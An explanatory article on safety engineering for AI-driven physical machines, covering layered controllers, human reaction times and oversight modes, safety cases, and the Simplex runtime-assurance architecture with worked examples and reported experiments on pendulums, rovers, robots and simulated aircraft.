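# AI modules and low-level controllers in safety-critical machines: layering, safety assurance and human oversight

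## The layers of an AI-driven machine and where people can intervene

An AI-driven machine is a physical device, such as a robot arm, a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump, in which a program trained on data chooses at least some of the movements or doses. In *Physical AI* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory describes the wider class as artificial systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world" through continuous feedback. Because a bad command can injure someone directly, designers of these machines draw on two disciplines older than machine learning. Control engineering keeps physical processes on target by measuring and correcting them, and functional safety deals with the parts of a machine that people rely on to prevent harm.

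Designers usually divide the machine into two parts. The upper part is the AI module, a learned component that predicts, adapts and issues commands or targets. The lower part consists of the low-level controller, a fast feedback program that turns a target into signals; the driver, the electronics that turn those signals into current or voltage; and the hardware, meaning sensors and actuators (motors, valves or pumps). The division matters for safety because the two parts suit different kinds of evidence. Engineers can analyse a short control program line by line, but not a network of millions of learned numbers. How much the division helps depends on which layer is allowed to overrule which, how the arrangement fails, and what a person can still see and stop.

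### One command through a motorised joint

The Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, offers a simple case. As *SENTINEL* (2025) describes it, the AI module, a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation, sends each joint a target angle 50 times a second (50 Hz). The network does not set the force. The low-level controller does that, 200 times a second, with a formula that engineers call proportional–derivative control:

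torque = K₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − K₂ × measured speed

Torque is turning force. The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. With illustrative values of 100 newton-metres per radian for K₁ and 2 for K₂, a knee at rest at 0.50 radians with a target of 0.60 gets 10 newton-metres of torque. When the knee is moving at 1 radian per second with 0.05 radians to go, the torque drops to 5 − 2 = 3 newton-metres.

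The driver feeds the motor the current that produces this torque, the motor turns, and a sensor on the joint measures the new angle. The low-level controller uses that reading in its next cycle, and the AI module uses it for its next command. Other machines use the same scheme at different speeds. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reports a 50 Hz network above a 500 Hz interface. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that balances and jumps, with a 50 Hz network above an 8,000 Hz controller. The controller therefore completes four cycles per AI command on the G1, ten on the other humanoid and 160 on the bicycle. During those cycles it keeps working toward the last target, even if conditions have changed.

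A layer's command authority is the range of commands that the layers below it will carry out. The lower layers set this range through the limits they enforce. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a 1 kHz controller on a Franka FR3 robot arm caps every torque at the joint's limit and lets no torque change faster than 990 newton-metres per second, or just under 1 newton-metre per cycle. If the 50 Hz AI module above it suddenly sends an extreme target that calls for 50 newton-metres, the torque takes about 50 milliseconds to build up, which gives the module time to send two more commands. However, these limits don't prevent a modest movement in a bad direction, such as towards a target where someone is standing.

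Motor drives can also block commands. *Sichere Antriebssteuerungen mit Frequenzumrichtern* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, lists the protective functions that manufacturers build into industrial motor drives. "Safe torque off" prevents the motor from producing torque, while other functions keep speed, torque or position within set bounds. The motor's strength is also a physical limit, which software cannot raise. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, therefore treats the physical layer as the last line of defence.

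The machine also needs a fixed order of priority for conflicting commands from people and programs. *AVD* (2026) describes a wheelchair that both its occupant and a remote operator can drive. An emergency-stop button overrides everything else. An on-board safety monitor ranks second and halts the chair if, for example, its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 50 cm in the direction of travel. The monitor can never start, resume or steer motion. The occupant's joystick ranks below the monitor and above the remote operator. Because the monitor can only stop the chair, a faulty monitor might strand the occupant, which is dangerous on a road crossing, but it cannot drive the chair into a wall.

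### Why engineers separate layers by speed

The pattern is much older than learned controllers. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Control Architecture*, find it in the Apollo spacecraft, the power grid, the internet and the human nervous system. In their three-layer model, decision making chooses goals and runs slowest. Trajectory planning works out a path at a moderate rate, and feedback control keeps the machine on that path. Feedback control runs fastest, above 1 kHz at the level of the motors.

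The split is mostly for computational reasons. Planning far ahead takes time, and an unstable body such as an aircraft or a walking robot needs correction before a planner could finish. A fast loop has time only for simple arithmetic. Matni and colleagues start from a single problem, to find a rule that achieves the mission, obeys physics and always keeps the machine in the safe region. Because this problem is too hard to solve whole, they give each layer its own copy of the machine's state, without requiring the copies to agree exactly. The remaining disagreement is the tracking error, the gap between where the plan puts the machine and where it is. The lower layer works to shrink this gap, and the planner has to leave room for it. In their running example, a small wheeled robot, the planner assumes an error of at most 0.05 units and moves the boundary of its permitted area inward by that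 amount.

They also give a condition under which a safe plan keeps the machine safe. Let *h* be the remaining safety margin, for instance the distance to an obstacle. The planning layer allows only velocities at which *h* shrinks no faster than α × *h* per second, so the machine slows as it nears the boundary. The low-level controller reduces its tracking error exponentially at rate λ. The machine stays safe if λ is greater than α and it starts with enough margin to absorb its initial error. The planner's guarantee therefore depends on the controller correcting errors faster than the plan lets the machine approach the boundary.

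An experiment with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, tested which control layer should enforce a safety rule. The robot had to place its feet on stepping stones, with a planner running at about 30 Hz above a controller running at 400 Hz. With the foot-placement rule in both layers, it missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with the rule only in the controller and six times with the rule only in the planner. This was one robot on one course, and the planner was an optimisation program rather than a learned one, but the result suggests that checks running at different speeds catch different problems.

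The theory is unfinished. Matni and colleagues say that choosing the number of layers, and what passes between them, is still partly an art, and they largely leave out learned components. They also distinguish "layers", which are functions, from "levels", which are the physical parts that carry out those functions. This distinction matters for safety because two layers that look separate on a diagram may run on the same processor.

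### What happens while a person reacts

Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a dangerous movement, decide to stop it and press a button. In that time, a 1 kHz controller completes 1,500 cycles. An AI module sends 300 commands if it runs at 200 Hz, or 75 if it runs at 50 Hz like the modules described above. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake.

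The figure of 1.5 seconds is cautious but realistic. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, saw it come toward them instead, and took 0.53 seconds on average to hit the stop button. The average plus two standard deviations, which covers most of the slower people, was 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm per second, the limit that Japanese guidance set for workers teaching a robot its movements, the arm covers just under 20 cm in that time, and a worker's face might be 20 to 30 cm away. The American standard and the International Organization for Standardization allowed 25 cm per second, which Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary", and at that speed the arm would cover 35 cm. In the paper's own pilot experiment, nine men reacted in 250 to 400 milliseconds,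 but they had practised, knew an overrun was coming and had nothing else to watch.

Real supervisors often do worse, for understandable reasons. Helander and colleagues divide the reaction into perceiving, deciding and moving. When deciding, people weigh the consequences of a needless stop against those of a missed one, and pressure to keep a production line moving makes them more likely to wait. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers performing beside robot arms while colleagues held the stop buttons. One button operator worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment, and after pressing she thought "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant watched a robot sit stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, because it sometimes freed itself. Experienced operators generally gave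 the robot more time than novices did. Waiting was sensible there because the worst outcome was a stuck robot, but it would be a poor habit beside a fast arm.

A person can choose the machine's goals, set its limits and stop it when a problem takes seconds to develop. Only another machine can check whether a given torque, speed or distance is acceptable in a given millisecond.

### Modes of human oversight

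Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, watch, correct and stop a machine, before or during its operation. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish modes of oversight for power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. With a human "in the loop", the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. With a human "in command", people set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules in advance, and the AI module works within them. Sharma and Pursiainen also allow for full automation, for example in balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to intervene and safeguards must be built into the design.

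In the timing example, nobody could approve 300 commands in 1.5 seconds, so approval makes sense for whole tasks ("restore power to this district", "move that crate") rather than motor commands. Supervision works where harm builds up more slowly than a person reacts. Limits set in advance are the only form of human control that works at 1 kHz, because a machine enforces them. One system will often need several modes at once. For example, one person may approve a task while another watches it, and both depend on a speed cap that an engineer chose months earlier.

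Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise that action is required and the causal power to carry it out. Many arrangements would not meet both conditions. A person with a stop button lacks the understanding if they cannot tell an odd movement from a dangerous one, and lacks the power if pressing the button takes effect 1.5 metres too late. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. This matters even more where oversight is a legal duty, as it is for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. Systemic oversight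 does not require fast reactions, but it can only prevent later accidents.

*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) argues that the delay in handing control to a person needs a known maximum. If that maximum is longer than the time left before harm, the robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

### Safe states, independence and the safety case

A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm, such as an emergency stop or a force limit. Many safety functions work by bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without causing harm. For a circular saw, that state is "power off". Werner and colleagues assume the same in their circuit examples, but their guide gives separate advice on loads held up by a motor, which may fall if the motor has no torque. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 therefore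 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power at once, category 1 brakes under power and then removes it, and category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. For some machines, no form of power-off is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking humanoid would fall.

A safety function protects people only if it still works when the thing it guards against has gone wrong. This property is called independence. It is lost in a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two layers that should protect each other. Suppose an AI module issues a dangerous command in one hour out of 1,000, and the safety monitor above the motors is out of order in one hour out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a million. If a tenth of the faults share a cause, such as a slipped joint sensor that both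 components read, they coincide in about one hour out of 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Designers can easily give two layers a shared cause of failure. On the humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, the neural network runs on the same computer as the program that estimates the robot's position and speed. The emergency stop on the wheelchair in *AVD* bypasses the main controller, but the prototype has no hardwired power cut separate from the safety controller, so the button would not work if the safety controller failed. Having two teams write separate programs is only a limited remedy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot simply assume that separately written versions fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish independence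 at the very low failure rates where it matters.

Engineers gather such arguments in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the work behind one. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, choose safeguards, turn these into requirements, verify that the finished system meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires every safety claim to have both evidence and reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

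### Why testing alone is not enough

The most obvious evidence for a learned controller would be a long record of operation without failures, but the record would have to be very long. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, that chance has to fall to 5%, which happens when *t* is about 3/*r*. For a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, this requires 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years for one machine or almost three and a half years for 1,000 machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target from aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated that testing would take more than a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000.

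Learning further weakens the evidence from test hours, for two reasons. Retraining produces a different program, so hours logged on the old one can't simply be carried over. The calculation also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, so it could pass any number of tests on similar pictures. Their report finds that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in all the ways that matter.

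Statistical methods can reduce the testing burden somewhat. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews deliberately pessimistic methods for self-driving cars that combine evidence of failure-free driving with prior knowledge. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each component in each situation, such as a type of weather or lighting, and updating it with data from the field. Such methods make better use of the evidence, but they do not provide data on rare events that nobody has yet recorded.

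The same arithmetic applies to the low-level controller, which is also software, but engineers do not have to rely on testing it. A spring-and-damper formula with a cap on torque is short enough to inspect, analyse and sometimes prove correct. According to the National Academies, existing formal methods for neural networks cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks.

### An unverified module above a trusted layer

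The central idea of layered safety is that an AI module can go unverified if a trusted lower layer blocks every command that would cause harm. Even if the module is wrong, erratic or under an attacker's control, the machine will be less useful but not dangerous. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which simple circuits near the actuators cap thrust and force a fail-safe response whatever the software above them has decided. A lower layer can also alter the command, stop the machine or switch to a simpler backup controller, and in each case engineers have to verify a small set of rules instead of a large network.

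This approach works only if the lower layer has its own evidence, from analysis as well as testing. The lower layer also needs sensors, power and computing that do not fail together with the AI module's, and the AI module must be unable to change the lower layer's limits. The lower layer must act early enough to leave room to brake, which is what requiring λ to exceed α means in practice. A safe state must also be reachable from every situation into which the AI module can bring the machine.

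The hardest condition to meet is probably that the rules cover the harm. A lower layer can enforce only rules written in terms of quantities it measures. A torque cap limits how hard a robot arm pushes, but it can't prevent the arm from handing someone the wrong bottle. Recognising such hazards usually takes a learned component, because they depend on what objects are and what people intend. For these hazards, the AI module needs its own safety evidence, however good the layers beneath it are.

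## The Simplex architecture: a learned controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to run an unverified AI module above a trusted layer. The AI module normally controls the machine, but a backup controller, simple enough for engineers to analyse, can take over at any moment. A safety monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and lets the AI module keep control only while the backup controller could still recover from whatever the module does next.

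### A method for upgrading factory software

The design began outside AI, in the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to upgrade industrial and defence software without shutting anything down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a research department that found a better production process and proved it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

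The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This works badly when engineers want to change the program. If they upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system follows the faulty output because it is now the majority. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

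They got around it by letting the two controllers send different commands, as long as both meet the machine's requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. A new controller can then run the machine while an old one stays in reserve, and engineers judge the new one by its effect on the machine. To demonstrate this, the team balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, inserting any bug they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

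In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the general principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. A short verified program can check whether its output is in order, and if the output is wrong or late, a slow verified program does the sorting instead. Commands to a machine are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. The system can still check whether the backup controller could handle the result, and if it could, the command is allowed.

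Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. It has a sophisticated flight controller of its own and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. The unverified component can also be a person, as in Sha's example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's choices, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

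### The switching rule and the recoverable region

The monitor needs to check that the next state is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough. A cart heading for a wall at full speed from 10 centimetres away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

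Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this region formally. Let *x* be the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state one time step after command *u*, and let *β*(*x*) be the command that the backup controller would give. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set that contains no unsafe states and satisfies this condition:

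if *x* is in *R*, then *f*(*x*, *β*(*x*)) is also in *R*.

The switching rule follows from it:

carry out the AI module's command *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*; otherwise carry out *β*(*x*).

A machine that starts in *R* stays safe. If the monitor accepts the AI module's command, the next state is in *R* because the monitor checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is in *R* by the definition of *R*. The machine therefore never leaves *R*, which contains no unsafe states.

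The safety case rests on the backup controller, the monitor and the model *f*, not on the quality of the AI module, so retraining the module does not invalidate any of the evidence. The monitor allows almost any command from the module when the machine is far from danger, but very few near the edge of *R*.

Engineers can rarely calculate *R* exactly, so they look for a smaller region that certainly lies inside it. They usually do this with a Lyapunov function, whose value *V*(*x*) is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls while the backup controller is running. It works like height in a bowl, where a marble that only rolls downhill cannot climb over the rim. If *V* falls throughout the region where *V*(*x*) < 1, and that region contains no unsafe states, then every state in it is recoverable.

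As an illustration, take a pole near upright with a tilt of θ radians and a speed of ω radians per second. Suppose the backup controller makes the pole accelerate at −16θ − 2ω, like a spring with a damper. Let *V* = 16θ² + ω². Then *V* changes at the rate

32θω + 2ω(−16θ − 2ω) = −4ω²,

which is never positive. Suppose also that the motor is strong enough to produce this acceleration whenever *V* is below 1. A tilt of 0.1 with a speed of 0.5 gives *V* = 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, so the AI module keeps control. A tilt of 0.2 with a speed of 0.7 gives *V* = 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, and the monitor switches. The backup controller might well have coped with the second state too, but the proof does not cover it. For machines with more variables, engineers write *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix of weights, and the region *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1 is an ellipsoid.

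### A cart approaching a wall

Some recoverable regions can be defined without a Lyapunov function. Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover travels *v*²/(2*a*) metres while braking to a stop from speed *v* at deceleration *a*, so it can recover as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

Suppose a cart moves toward a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. If switching to the backup controller takes 0.1 seconds, the cart travels another 0.3 metres before it brakes, so the switch must start at least 2.55 metres from the wall.

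This assumes that the AI module keeps the cart's speed constant during the switch. If it accelerates the cart at 2 m/s² instead, the cart covers 0.31 metres, reaches 3.2 m/s and then needs 2.56 metres to brake, a total of 2.87 metres. The rule therefore has to test the state that a command will produce as well as the present state.

Now suppose the AI module holds its speed but the range sensor reads 0.5 metres too far. When the sensor shows 2.55 metres, the wall is really 2.05 metres away. The cart travels 0.3 metres during the switch and has 1.75 metres left for braking, so it hits the wall at √(3² − 2 × 2 × 1.75) = √2, or about 1.4 m/s. The monitor and the backup controller both worked as designed, but the proof assumes that the monitor calculates the correct state from its sensors. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, they can add this to the threshold and switch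 at 3.05 metres, but they cannot choose a safe margin without knowing how large the error can be.

### Two isolated software domains on one chip

The proof also assumes that the monitor and backup controller run on time, whatever happens to the AI module's software. The conditions Sha says designers must verify include that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or backup controller, and that these two meet their deadlines. Neural networks make both conditions harder to meet because they usually run on large general-purpose systems such as Linux, which have unpredictable delays and give attackers many ways in. Running the AI module on a separate computer helps, but small machines may not have the space or power for a second one.

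Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026; first version released September 2025), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested a way to run the neural network and its backup controller on one chip. They used CLARE, a commercial hypervisor, which is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup controller, and only this domain can command the motors. CLARE gives each domain its own processor cores and memory and limits how far one domain can slow the other. Three of the seven authors have shares in the company that makes CLARE, as the paper discloses.

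### The pendulum experiment

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The task is to keep the pole upright. This is a hard test of timing because the pole falls quickly and the motor can never safely switch off.

Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain reads the angles of the arm and the pole, calculates their speeds and sends all four values to the rich domain. There, a small neural network with 769 parameters returns a motor command. Nesti and colleagues trained the network in simulation by an evolutionary method, keeping the best half of 50 candidate networks in each of 250 generations. The backup controller is a linear formula that multiplies the four values' deviations from their targets by fixed numbers. No low-level controller sits between the network and the motor, so safety depends on the monitor.

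The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It calculates *x*ᵀ*Px* and switches to the backup controller if the result reaches 1. It also checks that a fresh command has arrived from the network, so that a delay in Linux counts as a fault. Control returns to the network only when *x*ᵀ*Px* falls below 0.1. Without this gap between the thresholds, the controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

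The researchers pushed the pole to introduce a fault. In the run they show, the network then drove the pole toward instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which brought the pole back upright, and the network resumed control. Calculating *x*ᵀ*Px* for the monitor's checks never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The round trip between the safe domain and the network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, leaving only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond cycle in the worst case. A somewhat larger network on the same processor would probably miss some deadlines, and the monitor would then hand control to the backup.

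The researchers also tested the recoverable region by sampling points on its edge while varying the simulated pendulum's physical parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the backup controller failed, but acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee that no such point exists.

In the experiment, the monitor tested the present state instead of the predicted next one, although Nesti and colleagues say that a stability guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the omission never caused a failure in their tests. Leaving it out was a reasonable engineering judgement, but the pendulum's success therefore depended on this spare margin as well as on the proof.

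### The rover experiment

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. It measured distances with a lidar, a laser scanner that delivered a new scan every 100 milliseconds. The safe domain reduced each scan to three distances (ahead, left and right) and passed them to a neural network, which chose the speed and the rate of turn. The rover used a camera only to spot a printed code at the end of the course. This time both domains ran Linux, though the safe one ran a stripped-down version without internet access.

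Because the rover's wheels slid on the smooth floor, the researchers found safe distances by experiment instead of calculating a Lyapunov function, and set up three zones. In the outermost zone the safe domain caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, and in the next at 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. In the two outer zones, the safe domain therefore alters the network's commands instead of replacing the network, which makes the design partly a safety filter.

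Nesti and colleagues report four tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A constant command of nearly 3 m/s, the rover's top speed, toward a wall | The zones slowed and stopped the rover before it hit the wall |
| A normal run with the network limited to 1 m/s | The rover finished without a safety stop |
| A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The safe domain ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan |
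| A simulated attack that doubled the network's output, to 2 m/s at most | The rover weaved and the zones capped its speed, but it finished without a stop |

Doubling the output tested the design well because the network had never driven at such speeds and handled them poorly. The researchers concede that the attack was mild. The intruder could only multiply the speed and did not try to break out of the rich domain, so the test provides little evidence of how well the hypervisor resists a capable attacker. The paper shows individual runs and does not count successes over many trials, so it demonstrates that the mechanism works but gives no failure rate.

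The side zones are less well justified than the front ones. The researchers kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover needlessly. They argued that this was acceptable because the network could not exceed 1 m/s. However, that limit was part of the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not hit a wall at 2 m/s, but the argument for the side zones no longer applied to that run. The safe domain should enforce any limit that the safety case relies on.

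### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but a backup that only brakes will never finish the mission. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way to correct it while the backup is running.

The rule has two versions. In one, the monitor simulates the network driving the machine for a number of steps and returns control to the network if no new takeover would occur in that time. In the other, the monitor waits until the machine is some distance inside the switching boundary. Both return control only when the monitor would not immediately take it away again. The exact number of steps or distance made little difference in the experiments.

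While the backup controller is in control, the network runs in "shadow mode". It proposes a command at every step, which the machine does not carry out, and a simulation works out what the command would have done. If the command would have left the recoverable region, the network receives a large penalty and adjusts. Phan and colleagues compared this with a method that replaces each bad command with the backup's and trains the network on the replacement, without a penalty. They trained networks to balance a pendulum for a million time steps with each method and then tested them from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every test, while those trained with penalties never did. The result held for two learning algorithms. This is probably because a network that is never penalized for its mistakes doesn't learn to avoid them.

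Under Simplex, retraining the network on a live machine is acceptable in principle, even though nobody has tested the new version, because the safety proof does not depend on the network. The proof does assume that the monitor and both controllers can observe the machine's full state. Phan and colleagues state this assumption, which is often untrue outside a laboratory.

Automatic return also affects human oversight. The rover needed a person's approval to continue after a stop, whereas the pendulum's network regains control without approval and too quickly for a person to intervene. People can still monitor the safe domain's status on a web page. A machine that silently recovers from repeated bad commands will appear to its operators to be working properly unless someone counts how often the backup takes over.

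### A backup that nobody has verified

For many machines, engineers cannot prove that any backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require that proof. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.) The monitor checks a specific plan at each step instead of relying on a general guarantee about the backup.

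The AI module proposes one command. The backup controller extends it into a full sequence of commands that should end in a permanently safe state. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in separate circles until people can step in. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the whole sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If any part is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last stored sequence. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, provided it started with one.

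Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation with F-16 fighters flying toward one another across a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of drones. When three aircraft used these networks without Black-Box Simplex, two passed within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the closest pass was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft began circling as if in a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

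The drawback of Black-Box Simplex is the computing time it needs. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. A slow check does not endanger anyone, because the stored plan continues, but the machine would then seldom follow the AI module's commands. Black-Box Simplex also still depends on a correct monitor and an accurate model of the machine.

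### Recoverable regions built while the machine runs

A proof that covers every condition can make the recoverable region needlessly small. For example, a delivery robot on a gentle left-hand bend does not need a guarantee about sharp right-hand bends. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues apply this idea in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) to let the AI module drive for longer.

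The robot has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement. Before it sets off, a computer divides the possible bends in the path into narrow bands and the possible errors in position and heading into small cells. For each combination of band and cell, it calculates an envelope around everything the robot might do under the backup controller. It marks the cell as recoverable for that band if the envelope stays within the 1-metre limit and ends in a small central region, where a Lyapunov argument proves that the robot will stay within the limit. This takes about 100 minutes for each backup controller. While the robot is moving, the monitor looks up which bends lie ahead and keeps the cells that are recoverable for all of them. That took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle.

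The robot also has two backup controllers, a slower one that can recover from larger errors and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs for each of four set-ups and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups, the main controller could drift 0.44 metres on average before the monitor stepped in, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one backup, which is a modest gain for considerable extra design work.

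### Caution and repeated switching

The evidence suggests that whether Simplex is too cautious depends on its design. Critics often say it is, because a monitor that relies on a small proven region will take control away when nothing is wrong. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, in which the monitor switched only a short time before a violation became unavoidable. In Mehmood and colleagues' test with four aircraft, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart and stayed closer to their intended routes.

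Caution is still a real drawback where space is tight. The rover's corridor was narrow, for example, so the researchers accepted smaller zones. People who run a machine that stops too often will be tempted to do the same.

Repeated switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, and rapid changes wear out actuators. A gap between the two thresholds, like the one on the pendulum, usually prevents repeated switching. Jäger and colleagues varied such a gap in simulation and found no systematic effect, probably because their recoverable region extended well beyond the point where control returned. During a recovery, their robot also moves only from a slower-recovering backup to a faster one, so it cannot switch back and forth between them. Safety filters can chatter in a similar way near the boundary.

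### Wrong models

The more serious objection is that the model may be inaccurate. Suppose the cart's range sensor is correct but the floor is wet, so the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the model assumes. It starts braking 2.25 metres from the wall and hits it at √(3² − 2 × 1.5 × 2.25) = 1.5 m/s, slightly faster than with the faulty sensor.

Jäger and colleagues first measured this effect in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, where predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot on circular tracks. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, across the set-ups they tried. The limit was 1 metre.

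| Prediction horizon | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The one-step rule, which the theory supports, let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. A 10-step horizon looked safe in the realistic simulation but failed three times on the robot. Only a 15-step horizon kept the robot within the limit in every set-up. In the last test, a neural network trained on a human driver steered the robot around an urban course with a 12-step horizon. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs, with about one brief takeover in each. The researchers chose these horizons by trial and error, so the safety evidence for the real robot comes from testing, not from the proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the calculation.

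Another remedy is to allow for the uncertainty directly. Mehmood and colleagues had their monitor calculate every state that seven robots might reach, assuming limits on the errors in position and speed, instead of a single predicted path. This took about 2 milliseconds. The method works only if the true errors stay within the assumed limits. The set of possible states also grows with time, which makes the monitor more cautious. Damage is harder to allow for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so a backup controller designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Their design tries to handle software and physical failures together.

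### Faults shared through sensors and hardware

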